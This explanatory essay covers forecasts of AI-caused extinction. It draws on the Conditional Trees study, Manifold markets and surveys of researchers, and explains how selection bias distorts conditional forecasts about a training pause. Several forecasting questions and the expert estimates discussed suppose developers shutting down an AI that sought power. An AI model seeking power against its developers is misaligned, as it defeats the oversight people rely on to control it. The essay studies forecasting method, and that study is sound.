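For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events). They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, none of them about a pause. The closest is perhaps one about an international body that includes the United States and China and checks whether countries follow AI standards.

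For comparison, the researchers asked seven superforecasters about popular questions from forecasting sites. One was whether the United States would legally limit anyone's computing power before 2050. On average, the forecasters expected the answer to resolve only 0.13 percent of their uncertainty about extinction. Any limit would count, even a weak one that a single city imposed, so this is poor evidence about a strict national limit.

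*Conditional on the following events*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is based on four events from the same study. Its chance of extinction is 45 percent if developers shut down an AI for seeking power and 13 percent if they don't. It is 13 percent if revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk has to lie between the two numbers in each pair, so it can only be 13 percent, which would mean a shutdown is impossible. The market appears to have had only two traders, so probably nobody had a reason to correct the prices.

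### Baselines by group

Unconditional forecasts of catastrophe are much more common. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published *Conditional Trees*, also brought together 22 people in two groups, one concerned about AI risk and the other skeptical. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys machine-learning researchers, asking them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the question's wording. The median for the worst outcome was about 5 percent in 2022, according to Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*.

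| Group | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 11 concerned experts, *Conditional Trees* | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 16.8% (mean) |
| 8 skeptical superforecasters, *Conditional Trees* | The same | 0.25% (mean) |
| Experts in the institute's 2022 persuasion tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| Concerned group, disagreement study | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical group, disagreement study | The same | 0.12% |
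| Machine-learning researchers, AI Impacts | Extremely bad long-run outcome | about 5% (median) |
| Metaculus workshop | AI kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 2% (median) |

If a two-year pause halved the 0.25 percent risk that superforecasters estimate, it would remove about 0.06 percentage points of risk for each year of the pause. By McAleese's figures, other dangers would add about 0.09 points a year over the same period, so the pause would slightly raise total risk. By the concerned experts' estimates, halving the risk from AI would remove more than 4 points a year.

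The low baseline isn't very stable, though. When seven of the superforecasters answered a more detailed survey in early 2024, their average was 0.94 percent, mainly because one of them had raised their estimate from 1 percent to 4.2 percent. At 0.94 percent, halving the risk would remove about 0.24 points a year, and the pause would reduce total risk after all.

The difference between the groups also doesn't show whose forecasts to trust. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through recommendations, and every expert in the final survey was concerned while every superforecaster was skeptical. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the difference came from forecasting skill and how much from views people already held.

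### The chance that a pause happens

Participants in the 2023 workshop thought strong policies were unlikely. Their median forecasts were 15 percent for limits on computing power by 2027 and 16 percent for a treaty by 2030 making large American and Chinese training runs transparent to both countries. They were more hopeful about companies, giving a 50 percent chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly promise to restrain development or deployment before 2027. Forecasts like these can help adjust estimates of a pause's benefit for the chance that it is adopted, but these are more than three years old, and neither a transparency treaty nor a promise by three companies is a pause.

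Manifold's *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* copies a question from another site about whether one of these companies would pause its large training runs for safety reasons before 2026. Even a one-day pause would have counted, so a forecast could not be multiplied by an estimate of the risk reduction from a two-year pause. Manifold showed a 50 percent chance, but nobody had traded, and 50 percent is presumably just the starting value.

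In Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, 28 traders gave a 17 percent chance to an effective international moratorium, 33 percent to an AI winter, 27 percent to benign superintelligence and 23 percent to anything else. If the 17 percent is read as the share of surviving worlds that have a moratorium, a moratorium could go with either higher or lower survival, depending on the share of all worlds that have one. Suppose humanity's overall chance of survival is 80 percent. If a moratorium has a 15 percent chance of happening, survival is 91 percent likely with one and 78 percent likely without. If its chance is 20 percent, survival is 68 percent likely with a moratorium and 83 percent likely without.

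Open letters and polls about how fast AI should advance show what people want. Someone might want a slowdown to protect jobs while expecting no effect on the risk of catastrophe, or oppose one they think would reduce that risk. These preferences help show whether a pause is politically possible, but not how much risk it would remove.

### Why a helpful pause can look harmful

If a platform asked for the probability of catastrophe given a pause and given no pause, even perfectly accurate answers might not measure the pause's effect. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds.

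| | Alarming worlds | Calm worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Risk with a pause | 25% | 4% | 14.5% |
| Chance that a pause happens | 60% | 10% | 35% |

The pause helps in both kinds of world, but the conditional forecasts suggest otherwise:

1. Out of 100 worlds, 50 are alarming and 50 are calm. Pauses happen in 30 of the alarming worlds and 5 of the calm ones.
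2. Catastrophe strikes 7.5 of the 30 and 0.2 of the 5, so the risk given a pause is 7.7/35, or 22 percent.
3. The other 20 alarming worlds and 45 calm worlds don't pause. Catastrophe strikes 10 of the 20 and 2.25 of the 45, so the risk given no pause is 12.25/65, or 19 percent.

Imposing a pause on every world would reduce risk by 13 percentage points, even though forecast risk is 3 points higher if a pause happens than if it doesn't. The two forecasts describe different worlds, because people mostly pause when AI already looks dangerous. A forecast conditional on a pause therefore reflects both the effect of the pause and the evidence that the world is probably an alarming one.

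Even the causal effect differs between worlds that pause and worlds that don't. In the 35 worlds that pause, the risk would otherwise have been 44 percent, and pausing lowers it by about 22 points on average. In the 65 worlds that don't, a pause would lower the risk from 19 percent to 10, or by about 8 points. The 8-point figure may be the most relevant to campaigners, who are trying to bring about pauses that wouldn't otherwise happen.

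Forecasters at the 2023 workshop expected this kind of selection. They gave a 30 percent chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, compared with 10 percent otherwise. If a pause were three times as likely in the example's alarming worlds as in the others (60 percent versus 20 percent), the forecasts would be 19.75 percent with a pause and 20 percent without one, and comparing them would hide nearly all of the 13-point benefit.

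This is another reason not to infer much from the superforecasters' low score for limits on computing power. By the same measure, learning whether a pause happened in the original example would resolve 0.14 percent of the uncertainty about catastrophe, almost exactly what the superforecasters expected from those limits. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a forecaster can learn very little from an event that greatly reduces risk.

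In *Conditional Trees*, the concerned experts' estimates imply an extinction risk of about 24 percent if developers have to shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power, and about 10 percent if they don't. Shutting down such an AI presumably makes the world safer, but having to do so suggests that AI is more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit the study to causal links, so the experts did not make a mistake. The superforecasters also thought extinction somewhat less likely if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, possibly because such a world might have no AGI at all.

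Selection can also make a useless pause look effective. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds, governments are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of a pause is 50 percent. In the other half, governments are reckless, the risk is 40 percent and the chance of a pause is 10 percent. Even if the pause does nothing, the forecast risk is 15 percent with a pause and 29 percent without one. Timing produces a similar error, because a catastrophe in 2030 would prevent a pause in 2032, so any world that pauses in 2032 has already survived until then.

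The same problem affects the baselines. An unconditional forecast averages over futures with and without a pause. In the original example, that forecast is 20 percent, but the risk without a pause is 27.5 percent. A forecaster who expects governments to impose a pause may therefore report a fairly low risk and still think the risk would be much higher without one.

### Asking about an imposed pause

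One way around selection is to ask about a pause that starts for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks. A pair of questions could read like this:

- Suppose an unexpected court ruling, which reveals nothing new about AI, stops all training of systems more capable than today's best for two years from 1 January 2027. Every country complies. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?
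- What is the probability if the court rules the other way and nobody pauses during those two years?

In the two-world example, the right answers would be 14.5 and 27.5 percent. The scenario is artificial, and a real pause would come with public alarm that might make governments more willing to keep it. Researchers could ask separately about compliance, or state how many countries join. AI Impacts could similarly ask its survey respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence arrives ten years late because governments agreed to halt frontier training.

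A coin toss would serve the same purpose as the court ruling, since its result is unrelated to AI. In principle, a government could set a 5 percent chance that a lottery would decide whether to pause. Bets in a prediction market would count only if the lottery made the decision, and traders would otherwise get their money back. Prices would then reflect what traders thought the pause itself would do. A government seems unlikely to decide such a question by lottery, but a company could randomly choose which of its new models to hold back for 60 days. That would measure effects on research and lesser incidents, though not on catastrophe.

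A more natural version compares a world where a treaty passes by one vote with a world where it fails by one vote. The two worlds are almost identical until the vote, so forecasters would have little reason to infer different levels of danger from the result.

Researchers could also ask forecasters about each kind of world separately. In early 2024, the superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four events, and the extinction risk in each combination. Researchers could replace one of the four events with a pause and compare combinations that differ only in whether a pause happens. In the example, separating alarming worlds from calm ones would recover the full 13 points. This works only if the other events capture everything that affects both the chance of a pause and the risk. Even with four events, the researchers found the survey too laborious to give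 to the experts.

In any of these designs, the same people should probably estimate the risk both with and without a pause. Estimates of the risk without a pause vary so widely that two groups of five or six people could, by chance, differ by more than the effect of a pause. McCaslin and colleagues describe a later stage of this kind of research, "risk mitigation forecasts", in which experts and skilled forecasters would predict which policies reduce risk most and what they might cost. These could include a forecast for a pause.

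### Scoring the answers

Forecasting platforms normally judge forecasts by waiting for the outcome. The world will either pause or not, so forecasts for the other case can never be checked. Forecasts of extinction are hard to check even for the case that happens. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 0.25 percent for extinction by 2100, and concerned experts gave 16.8 percent. Extinction would favor the experts' estimate by a factor of 67, but nobody would be left to record it. If humanity survives, that outcome will have been only 1.2 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts', so waiting seven decades would barely help to decide between them.

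Markets have this problem too, because a trader who correctly bets on extinction can't collect. The pseudonymous LessWrong post *scrooge mcduck's shortform* argues that this biases extinction markets, and offers markets on outcomes that people would survive.

There is also little evidence that people are good at conditional forecasts. Many forecasters in *Conditional Trees* first gave impossible answers, in which an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, and were prompted by the software to revise them. Eight superforecasters had earlier given snap judgments of about a minute on most of the same questions. For questions about events by 2030, the correlation between the two rounds in how informative they found each question was only 0.03. One person thought there was only a 0.5 percent chance that AI would lock large numbers of people out of banking, voting or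 travel by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it did. That answer alone made the question rank as the most informative of those for 2030.

Researchers could instead reward people for predicting what another careful panel will say. The superforecasters in the study gave their own answers and also estimated the experts' answers. Such predictions can be scored within weeks, but this method rewards knowing what others think, so a panel that shared a mistake would score well.

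McCaslin and colleagues also suggest a check: surveying people again once the first events have resolved to see whether their estimates changed as they had predicted. If a pause began, a consistent forecaster in the two-world example would raise the probability of catastrophe from 20 percent to 22 percent, while still believing that the pause had roughly halved the risk.
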